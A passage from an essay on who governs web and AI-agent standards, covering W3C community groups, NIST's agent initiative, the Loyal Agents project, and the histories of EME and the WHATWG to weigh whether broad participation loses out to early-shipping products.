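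W3C also hosts community groups, which are much easier to start. A proposed group on presenting web pages to agents needed only five supporters with W3C accounts, according to W3C's *Web Content Browser for AI Agents Community Group* (2026). Another group, W3C's *Agent-to-Web Framework (A2WF) Community Group*, aims to let website owners publish machine-readable rules for agents. These groups don't speak for W3C's members, and no browser or shop has to follow any specifications they publish.

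Objections carry more weight when they come from a company that would have to build the feature. WebMCP is a proposal for websites to offer agents actions they can call directly. Cloud Four's *Improvements to Web for AI Should Benefit All Users* quotes Apple's Safari team objecting that agents would get richer information than people who use screen readers or keyboards. A disability group could make the same argument, but Apple can also leave WebMCP out of Safari.

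The US standards agency, NIST, launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. The initiative supports industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research into agents' security and identity. The public could comment on its early documents, but NIST decides what to do with the comments, and following its guidance is voluntary for companies.

Loyal Agents, a joint project of Consumer Reports and Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, explores how to build and test agents that serve the user's interests, as a lawyer must serve a client's. The project has no authority over any protocol. But Consumer Reports has long influenced manufacturers by testing their products and publishing the results, and it could do the same with shopping assistants. For example, it could measure how often each assistant picks a dealer that pays the assistant's maker, without needing a standards body's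 approval.

| Work on agents | Who may join | Who decides | Published by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IETF | Anyone | Group chairs judge consensus; a steering group approves standards | Draft requirements |
| W3C architecture group | People W3C's members elect; anyone may comment | The group | A note on user agents' duties |
| W3C community groups | Anyone with a W3C account | Each group | Group charters and proposals |
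| NIST initiative | Anyone may comment | NIST | A request for information on security; a concept paper on identity |
| Loyal Agents | Participants the two organisers work with | Consumer Reports and Stanford | Research and accounts of public discussions |

### Whether wide participation favours whoever ships first

A common argument against this kind of openness is that it takes too long. While a broad group debates, a company releases a product, other developers build on it, and the group can only approve what already exists. A small committee might at least produce a shared standard before that happens.

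EME fits the second half of this argument well. Streaming Media's *W3C Announces Publication of EME as a Recommendation or Web Standard* notes that Chrome, Internet Explorer, Safari, Firefox and Edge all supported it by 2016, a year before W3C approved it. Berners-Lee (2017), in *On EME in HTML5*, defended approval as a way to get browsers to work together, and warned that vendors would otherwise build EME outside W3C.

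The first half fits less well. The browser makers and Netflix wrote the EME proposal themselves and began shipping it within about a year, so W3C's slowness wasn't why the browser makers started building it. A faster W3C would have approved the same copy protection sooner, and opponents would still have had no way to stop a browser maker from shipping it.

The debate may also have improved EME. Berners-Lee judged EME better for users' security, privacy and accessibility than the alternatives (InfoQ, 2017), and the final standard works only on sites with encrypted connections. Users therefore got some protection from the process, but not the right to copy.

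HTML is a stronger example of a standards body losing control. Browser makers set up their own group, the WHATWG, in 2004 because they disliked W3C's direction. Van Kesteren, who had co-edited the 2007 document that put users first, complained in *W3C TPAC* (2012) that W3C's process served lawyers above everyone else and left official standards with known bugs. In 2019 W3C agreed to stop publishing its competing version of HTML, which left the WHATWG in charge.

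That story supports the worry about speed, but the delay came partly from formal approvals and patent rules, not from consumer groups' questions. Small committees can also be slow, as UCP's council has been with returns. Europe's AI committee, most of whose members came from companies and consultancies, missed its original April 2025 deadline. Wide participation does cause problems when every side has to agree, as it did with Do Not Track.

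Agent protocols that shipped first already have a clear advantage. Reddy and colleagues published their requirements 13 months after A2A became public, and they expect some agents to translate between future IETF protocols and A2A or MCP. An IETF standard would have to offer something extra to make companies switch, or get its best ideas adopted into A2A, whose eight-company committee would decide which ones to accept.

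Outsiders can occasionally get a feature into a standard too. In 2012 web developers wanted a way to send smaller images to phones, but the WHATWG preferred a different design. In *The Unbearable Lightness of HTML5*, Zeldman (2012) invoked the priority of constituencies against the WHATWG, a group that browser makers had created to serve themselves. The argument alone wasn't enough, and developers then raised money online to pay a programmer, Yoav Weiss, to build their design into Chrome's engine. It became part of HTML in 2014. A consumer group could likewise pay for working code for a UCP returns extension, though a large shop and a popular assistant would still have to turn it on.
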